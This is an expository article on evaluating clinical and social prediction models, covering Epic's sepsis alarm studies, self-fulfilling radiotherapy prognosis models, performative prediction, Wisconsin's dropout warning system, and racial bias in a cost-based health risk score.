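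Besides leakage, earlier predictions may also be less accurate because they have less data behind them. The records of patients with sepsis held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two windows, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's fall of 0.09 reflects the shortage of early data, more than half of the fall in Epic's model would have happened without leakage. The remaining 0.06 is the best evidence in the study that Epic's model depended on doctors' suspicions.

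The third window is also an imperfect stand-in for what doctors knew, because they may order a lactate test or antibiotics without suspecting sepsis. The study covered only one hospital, and results from elsewhere vary. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill.

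### When sepsis begins

Many newer models are trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Researchers can't read suspicion from a record, so they infer it from a culture and a course of antibiotics. The label therefore depends on doctors' orders too. If a patient has sepsis and nobody treats it, the record shows no sepsis, and a correct alert is counted as a false alarm.

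The onset time is also a poor guide to when treatment should start. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that perfectly predicted the onset two hours ahead could still be five hours late for such a patient. Eight written cases are a small sample, and recommending early treatment is easier on paper than on a busy ward. But even if the true gap is half as long, an alarm a few hours before the official onset may come after clinicians would have started treatment.

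### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Andrew Wong also led the largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across all predictions, and fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 before onset. In the cases the new version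 caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors' first order, depending on the site.

This is a real improvement, but the figures leave out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. The alarm was also live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help create the label that makes the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

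Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the new version silently for 198,494 encounters at another health system. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 for the definition behind Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the one used in national surveillance. Restricting the test to predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference. But for Sepsis-3, the AUC fell to 0.75 when only predictions made before the first lactate order were counted, so the new version may still rely partly on what doctors have begun to suspect. It had a positive net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight.

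### What to fix before the test

Testers need to choose the moment of prediction before they see the results, and decide whether to count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both ways for the new version in 31,951 hospital stays. To count by patient, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, but ward staff don't know in advance which eight hours those will be. When they instead checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

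Other researchers who evaluated individual predictions found higher AUCs. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Tuttle and colleagues may have found a lower AUC because they tested the model without local training and calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay before averaging. With hourly AUCs, a model can't score higher just by assigning more risk soon after admission, when sepsis is most common.

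The comparison with existing care also needs to be set in advance. A sepsis case that the alarm catches after the doctor has caught it should not count as a gain. Excluding such cases reduced the model's successes from 843 to 183 in the 2021 study. The comparison should include how much sooner the alert came, because a doctor may need more than a few minutes' warning to act differently.

Finally, a hospital should state how many alerts its staff can handle and test the alarm with the silencing rules it will use. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert cut the average AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress a later, useful one. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a predictive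 value of about 60% is a reasonable balance. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the new version never exceeded 50% at any threshold. A lower value might be acceptable if the response is a quick look by a nurse, but not if it is a course of antibiotics. The threshold also has to be set locally, because Wong and colleagues needed a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another to catch 60% of cases.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

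An alarm may meet all these conditions and still not help patients, while a poor AUC doesn't rule out that an alarm might help them. When Kamran and colleagues published their results, Epic replied that other hospitals had used the same model with different workflows. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and that patients had received antibiotics about 40 minutes earlier with it.

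The first figure is weak evidence. Dutta and colleagues trace a 44% reduction to a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert and identified sepsis from billing codes. An alert can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients without saving anyone. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. If staff also diagnose 60 mild cases, and three of those patients die, the death rate falls from 20% to about 14%.

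A gain of about 40 minutes has better support. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports on a study of Epic's model in an emergency department. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the study as randomised, with 598 sepsis patients. With alerts, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The system also notified a pharmacist, which may explain part of the improvement. This is compatible with Kamran and colleagues' findings, because an alert that comes after a doctor suspects sepsis can still speed up treatment.

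The same review describes a trial in Thailand of a different learned model. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes.

Evidence on deaths is less clear. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.18, so the effect of the alerts could be anything from a 40% reduction in the odds of death to an 18% increase.

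Their search ended before the publication of SCREEN, a much larger trial with 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals. Groups of wards switched on an alarm in random order, two months apart. On the wards still waiting, the software recorded alerts but didn't show them. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff saw the alerts. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the trial's report for never discussing whether a statistically significant reduction was large enough to matter clinically. The report's one-sentence conclusion also omits the crude absolute reduction in risk and doesn't mention that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. The alarm used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so the trial supports sepsis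 alerts in general but doesn't show that a learned model adds anything.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a study of one health system, reports the most favourable recent figures on deaths for Epic's model. After staff began to see the scores in August 2024, 1.21% of inpatients died from any cause, a third fewer than the 1.82% that a statistical model trained on earlier records had predicted. If sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths there, as it does nationally, the alarm would have had to prevent nearly all sepsis-related deaths to account for the difference. Other changes in patients or care probably explain much of it.

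A larger randomised trial is now recruiting. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Sepsis Early Prediction System Score (SEPSys Score) and RESCUE Score* describes a trial of two new risk scores in 150,000 patients, with a start date of February 2026. The primary outcome is a length of time measured from when a patient's score becomes elevated, so the trial may show whether staff act sooner before it shows whether more patients survive.

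## Rationing radiotherapy: an accurate model that does harm

A sepsis alarm prompts staff to do more for a patient, but hospitals also use predictions to decide who gets less treatment. In small-cell lung cancer, for example, doctors use prognostic scores to identify patients with a poor outlook and spare them a burdensome treatment that seems likely to fail. Using a model this way can lead to more deaths while raising the model's AUC, according to van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

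In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to ease the disease rather than cure it. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the benefits outweigh the side effects for them. Researchers use past records to train a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats patients who gain nothing from it instead of those who would benefit.

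The numbers below are invented. Radiotherapy has no effect on slow tumours, but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for patients with fast ones.

| Survivors at six months | Slow tumours (500 patients) | Fast tumours (500 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 600 (60%) |
| Hospital treats only slow tumours | 350 (70%) | 150 (30%) | 500 (50%) |

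Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model gives only two scores, here 70% and 50%, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that had the lower one. Before the change, these were 350/600 and 250/400, so the AUC was (0.583 + 0.625) / 2, or about 0.60. Afterwards, both are 350/500, so the AUC is 0.70. The new policy caused 100 deaths, all among patients whom the model had already ranked low, and this made its ranking look better. If the model predicts survival for slow tumours and death for fast ones, its accuracy rises too, from 600 patients classified correctly before the change to 700 after it.

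### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital acts on it, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. Their results assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only the group with the higher score, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They also assume that each group includes some patients who have the predicted outcome and some who do not.

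Under these assumptions, a model is self-fulfilling if the treatment does not make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and it is not self-fulfilling if the treatment makes that outcome less likely in both. The policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. None of these conditions depends on how well the model predicted past cases, so a high held-out score does not rule out harm.

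Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises when the gap in outcomes between the groups widens and falls when it narrows. Whether a wider gap is beneficial depends on which group's outcomes changed.

| Use of the model | Past policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a good outcome; hospital treats those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Predicts a good outcome; hospital treats those likely to have it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
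| Predicts a bad outcome; hospital treats those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Predicts a bad outcome; hospital treats those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the top row, and many preventive treatments are in the bottom row. Suppose 500 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 500 have a 20% risk. A new drug, given only to the first group, lowers their risk to 25%. It prevents 75 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw a policy that was working.

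The definition of harm covers only the outcome that the model predicts. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital's policy caused 100 deaths, but it also spared 500 patients the side effects of treatment. That would be worthwhile only if avoiding one course of treatment were worth at least a fifth as much as being alive at six months. Some patients with end-stage cancer might value it that highly. But the hospital could have spared just as many patients without causing any deaths by treating only the fast tumours. That better policy would have kept the AUC at 0.60, which is lower than the AUC under the policy the hospital used.

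### Monitoring a model in use

Regulators expect developers to monitor medical models after release. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance published by American and European regulators between 2021 and 2023 focuses mostly on predictive performance. They also suggest that a low AUC after release, such as the sepsis alarm's at Michigan, may sometimes occur because a model helps patients, though they offer no evidence that the alarm prevented any cases.

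*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates this effect with a published hospital model. The simulation starts with patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, then assumes that staff treat some of them and prevent some of the bad outcomes. The AUC fell further the more often staff acted and the better the treatment worked, although the model's predictions had not changed.

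They also propose a correction for when the hospital knows how much the alerts changed the overall rate of the bad outcome. The hospital divides this change by the share of patients flagged and subtracts the result from the observed predictive value. This gives the predictive value the model would have had if nobody had acted on the alerts. In the heart-attack example, 25% of flagged patients have a heart attack after the drug arrives. The alerts lowered the overall rate by 7.5 percentage points and flagged half of the patients, so the corrected value is 25% + 7.5%/0.5 = 40%, the risk without the drug.

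The correction works only if the model makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influences care only through its alerts. It also needs an estimate of the treatment's effect that isn't biased by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, and nobody can fully check for such bias. A hospital that knows how much the alerts changed outcomes already has better evidence about the policy than any corrected AUC.

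Without such an estimate, a decline is hard to interpret. *Validation is not enough* reports on a clinical system whose AUC was 0.82 in validation and 0.78 from the seventh month of use. Its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71, so its predictions had become too extreme. Successful treatment of high-risk patients could produce this pattern, but so could a change in the patients or in how staff keep records.

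### What calibration reveals

Checking calibration would have given a warning in the radiotherapy case. The model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 30% survive once the hospital stops treating them. But the heart-attack model also becomes miscalibrated, because the treatment works.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result in the same two-group setting. If a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated after the hospital acts on it, then each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different one that makes no difference to the predicted outcome. When a calibrated model gives the two groups different scores, each score equals that group's actual outcome rate under the old policy. If the scores are still correct under the new policy, neither group's rate has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model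 is not useful for treatment decisions.

That goes too far if the treatment has side effects. Suppose the hospital treated only patients whose risk of death was above 40%. It would then treat patients with fast-growing tumours but not those with slow-growing ones. Survival would stay at 60% and the model would stay calibrated, yet 500 patients would avoid a pointless treatment. The result is also weaker with more than two groups, because two of them may have the same score. A treatment could then help one group and harm the other equally, and the model would still look calibrated.

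The direction of a calibration error can be more informative than its existence. The radiotherapy model learned from a time when everyone was treated, so the 50% survival it predicts for patients with fast-growing tumours estimates how they would have done with treatment. Without treatment, 30% survive, so the difference of 20 points estimates the harm of withholding it. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines this method in real radiotherapy, where researchers use models of older techniques to judge whether newer ones, such as proton therapy, cause fewer complications. The estimate can be unbiased if the model predicts well for those patients. But if sicker patients start arriving at about the time the policy changes, the estimated harm will include deaths that the policy didn't cause.

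### Retraining on the model's own effects

A hospital that notices the miscalibration may retrain the model on recent records, a common response to distribution shift. The new model predicts 30% survival for patients with fast tumours, which is now correct, so the hospital continues to withhold treatment and later records match the prediction. The model has an AUC of 0.70 and is perfectly calibrated, but 100 more patients in every 1,000 die than under the original policy.

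A prediction is called performative if it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a borrower will default. The bank therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from that model's use. Repeated retraining leads to such a model under certain mathematical conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If these conditions fail, retraining may never settle on one model.

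The retrained radiotherapy model is stable in this sense, but its stability does not show that patients receive good care. Perdomo and colleagues also define performative risk, a model's average error on the data that its own use produces. This risk is lower under the harmful policy. With calibrated predictions, the Brier score is 0.23 if the hospital treats everyone and 0.21 if it treats only slow tumours, because a 30% chance of survival leaves less uncertainty than a 50% chance. Minimising prediction error therefore rewards the hospital for making deaths more predictable, so the measure has to include the value of survival.

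*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that one can always find predictions that influence outcomes and are still calibrated afterwards. This is compatible with the two-group theorem because that theorem also requires calibration on the old data. Perdomo adds that such predictions can be undesirable, and that some explain none of the variation in outcomes.

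Acting on predictions can also stop doctors from learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the prediction does not change the outcome, such as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. The death seems to confirm their judgement, but a patient whom treatment could have saved would also have died. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. Even if the technology improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on any of them.

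*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. The radiotherapy hospital would then rely on records from before the policy change, which would become less useful as treatments improved.

### Beyond two groups

Real models use many features, and most hospitals have treated some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, so the table cannot be used to interpret a change in AUC at a typical hospital. They recommend it only for checking afterwards whether a model adopted without proper evaluation may have done harm. Their simulations relax one condition by letting the treatment help one group and hurt the other. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared, even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

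The table is also based on the assumption that doctors follow the model mechanically. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a perfectly rational doctor who uses the prediction to learn how well a treatment works. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has two months to live. A heavy dose may seem worth trying if the doctor thinks the model was trained on data from patients who had little treatment, but palliative care seems better if the doctor thinks they had the heaviest treatment available.

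In the simulations, the doctor chose between two doses with the help of a correctly specified model trained on 1,000 patients. The model improved outcomes in some settings, but a single mistaken belief held by the doctor sometimes made them worse than with no model. The study had no real doctors, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives developers a reason to state how the patients in their training data were treated.

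### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

The antibiotic decision in the first section needed only one probability, because the patient either already had an infection or did not. Future survival depends on the treatment, so the doctor needs to know the chance of survival both with and without radiotherapy. That chance is 70% either way for slow-growing tumours, but 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without it for fast-growing ones. A patient who would accept the side effects for a gain of at least five percentage points should have radiotherapy if the tumour is fast-growing and decline it otherwise.

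Estimates of this sort are called predictions under intervention. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that most models instead predict what happens under current care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for statins that people started during the study. Someone may therefore seem to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug. Similarly, asthma seemed protective in pneumonia data because hospitals had treated patients with asthma intensively.

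Adding treatment to the model as another input does not solve the problem. A New Zealand model of heart disease, built from the records of over 400,000 people, predicts a five-year risk of 11% for one female smoker on blood-pressure medication, and 8% if she is off the medication and everything else is the same. A doctor who read that difference as the drug's effect would stop her medication. The difference probably arises because doctors prescribe the drug to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include.

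Leaving out one group of patients doesn't help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it.

Testing a prediction under intervention is difficult because each patient experiences only one treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) addresses this for statins by adjusting the survival times of people who started the drug to estimate how long they would have lived without it. It then tests the model's calibration and ranking in the usual way. The test is less reliable if the assumed effect of the drug is inaccurate.

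### Judging a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. A common method gives more weight to past patients whose treatment was rare under the old policy but would be common under the new one. For n patients with features X, treatment A and outcome Y,

estimated average outcome = (1/n) Σ Y × π(A | X) / b(A | X),

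where π is the probability that the new policy gives the treatment and b is the probability that the old one did. Suppose the hospital had left a random 20% of patients with fast tumours untreated. Of these 100 patients, 30 survive. Each counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients, so the estimate is 150 survivors out of 500 if the hospital treats none of them, which is correct.

The method requires b to be above zero for every treatment that the new policy would give, a condition called positivity. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) asks readers to check a platform's records for cases where this condition fails. At the radiotherapy hospital it fails for every patient with a fast-growing tumour. The hospital had treated them all, so no analysis of its records could have shown what would happen to them without treatment. Any warning had to come from another source, such as the 1966 paper that van Amsterdam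 and colleagues cite on how tumours with different growth rates respond to radiation.

Even when the data include untreated patients, those patients may differ from the treated ones. If doctors had withheld radiotherapy from the frailest 100, perhaps only 20 would have survived. The same calculation would then give 100 survivors out of 500, and radiotherapy would seem to raise survival by 30 percentage points instead of 20. Researchers can adjust for frailty only if someone recorded it.

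Randomisation removes this problem. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone trains a model, to find out whether they affect outcomes. If the outcome rates in the two groups have a sum of s and a difference of d, they estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

people for a test at the usual 5% level. For fast tumours, with survival of 50% and 30%, this gives about 46 patients per group. But the formula makes no allowance for bad luck, and a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes about 93 per group. If the survival rates were 50% and 48%, even the formula's minimum would be about 4,800. The experiment would also deny some patients an effective treatment at random, and Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests may be unethical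 in health care.

### Testing the policy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best evidence comes from a trial that gives some randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial measures the full effect of giving doctors the model, including how they respond to its predictions.

Doctors' responses to the model can matter as much as the model itself. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, distinguish between whether a doctor considers a recommendation, what the doctor then decides, and which treatment the patient receives. They warn that a single figure for how often doctors follow a model does not define a policy. Suppose the radiotherapy doctors follow the model 75% of the time, overriding it for 250 of the 1,000 patients. Overall survival is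 55% if they treat 250 patients with fast tumours against its advice, but 50% if they instead withhold treatment from 250 patients with slow tumours.

Ordinary records often can't establish whether the model's score influenced a treatment decision. They may show that a patient received the recommended treatment, but the doctor might have chosen it anyway. Even a log showing that the score was in the database does not prove that anyone saw it before deciding.

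A trial also tests only one version of a model, and developers may update it soon afterwards. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier trial to calculate the best and worst average outcomes that a new version could plausibly produce. The calculation assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that predictions do not change the correct answer. The second assumption may be reasonable for a model that helps a radiologist recognise pneumonia, because the prediction doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. It fails for the radiotherapy model, whose prediction of death can come true because the hospital acts on it.

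## School dropout and health-care scores: who gets help

The hospital in the radiotherapy example withheld treatment from the patients with the worst outlook. Schools and health systems more often use risk scores to give extra help to people who seem likely to do badly. There is rarely enough help for everyone, so moving one person up the list moves someone else down. Researchers have examined two such American systems in detail. One alerts Wisconsin's schools to pupils who may not graduate, and the other selects patients for extra care.

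### Wisconsin's warning system

Wisconsin's education department introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income, race and school size, to estimate each middle-school pupil's probability of graduating from high school on time. Staff see this score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of pupils get the high-risk label each year. The department advises schools to attend to these pupils first but does not require them to.

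*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) compared the predictions with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and 70% of those at high risk. The AUC was 0.80. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, but pupils with higher scores graduated more often, which is enough for deciding whom to see first.

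The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* was more critical. It found that the system is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicts that a pupil won't graduate on time. But a pupil gets the high-risk label when the estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of error, is below 78.5%. Even a perfect model would give the label to pupils with a 70% chance, most of whom would graduate. As with biopsies, whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged.

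In Wisconsin, the consequences of a high-risk label vary. Tutoring does little harm to a pupil who would have graduated anyway. But middle schools in Racine once used the system to choose pupils for a programme that sent disruptive children to a separate classroom. Pupils told The Markup that the high-risk labels were stigmatising and discouraging. One superintendent said the state had handed over the data without explaining it.

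### The effect of the label

Pupils with a high-risk label graduate less often than others, but they were already in more difficulty, so this comparison can't show whether the label helped them. Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares pupils just above and just below the cutoff. The margin of error is about three points for nearly everyone, so a pupil with a score of 75.4% gets the high-risk label and a pupil with 75.6% gets the moderate one. Two such pupils are almost alike, and chance largely determines which label each gets. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause.

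Let u be a pupil's score plus the margin of error, let t be the cutoff of 0.785, and let H be 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one. For pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, the researchers fitted

chance of graduating = α + τH + βH(u − t) + γ(u − t).

This fits one straight line on each side of the cutoff. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is τ, the estimated effect of the label.

Using data on 1,888 pupils, Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. For the step from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. A gain of five points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are compatible with no effect or slight harm.

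The study's interval for the system's effect on graduation among high-risk pupils includes both zero and a gain of 11 points. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, therefore went too far in reporting that the system had no effect. The study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

The estimate also covers only part of what a school would want to know. It applies to pupils near the cutoff, and a pupil with a score of 40% may respond to help quite differently. It compares a high-risk label with a moderate one, not with having no warning system. It also combines the effects of whatever each school did after seeing the label, which in some schools may have been nothing. The analysis included only the roughly two-thirds of districts that logged in at least once a year, but logging in doesn't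 show that anyone acted on the scores. In The Markup's informal survey, only 38% of the 80 districts that replied used the predictions.

Randomised trials of similar systems had already produced modest results. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that randomly assigned warning systems to some of 73 schools, with about 38,000 pupils in total, in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence. The trial found no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grades, and schools had considerable trouble implementing the system. A second trial, which followed 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Both trials were too short to determine whether more pupils graduate. Even so, at least eight more states were building similar systems, according to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify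 potential dropouts*.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Even if the extra help works, a school system may not need individual scores to decide where to send it. Perdomo and colleagues trained two models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available data, while the other used only facts about the pupil's surroundings, such as the size of the year group, the school's average mathematics score and the district's median income. Each model then identified the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk.

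Of the pupils the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the model without individual data. The full model was therefore better at finding pupils in difficulty, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for the decision. Suppose that help adds five percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, unless the chance is already above 95%. Either model would pick about 7,150 of the roughly 65,000 pupils in each Wisconsin grade, and helping them would lead about 360 more to graduate.

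This result depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. If help instead prevented one failure in eight, the full model would do better, with about 350 additional graduates against 290, because more of the pupils it picks would otherwise fail. The regression discontinuity can't distinguish these possibilities because it measured the effect at a single point on the scale. Help may instead have a larger effect on the pupils picked by the model without individual data, since they had better attendance and test scores and so may need less help to reach the standard for graduation.

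Choosing by surroundings misses some struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test were not selected this way, although the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that staff in those schools have more time for each pupil who needs help. The method also requires much less personal data, and it can direct money to improvements that pupils share, such as smaller classes. The argument depends on dropouts being concentrated in a few schools, as in Wisconsin, where five of more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the argument to places like New York City without further study.

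The state had a similar plan in 2011, when, according to The Markup, its education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor cut school funding instead, and the department turned to prediction. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend, a former Milwaukee pupil, similarly proposes that the state use its predictions to improve schools in high-risk areas rather than to label children.

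### Predicting cost instead of illness

Wisconsin's system at least predicts the outcome that the state wants to change. Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. They use commercial risk scores to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used score that predicts how much a patient's care will cost (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019).

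The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who could propose them for it. The researchers also had the product's inputs, the target it was trained on, and the patients' later costs and medical records, so they could look for the cause of any disparity, whereas outside researchers can usually study only what such a product does.

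The score was good by the usual standard, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and other measurements of diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

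Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to the choice of cost as the target. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Possible reasons for this include poor transport, demands from work or childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination. A model that predicts cost correctly therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are. The score did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have solved the problem. More test data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the target was wrong. An industry review of the ten most widely used scores had also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

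To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so they also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and compared the top 3% of patients picked by each.

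| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The patients the new model selected accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs. These programmes mainly work by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that made the change would lose little of what it was trying to achieve.

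The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

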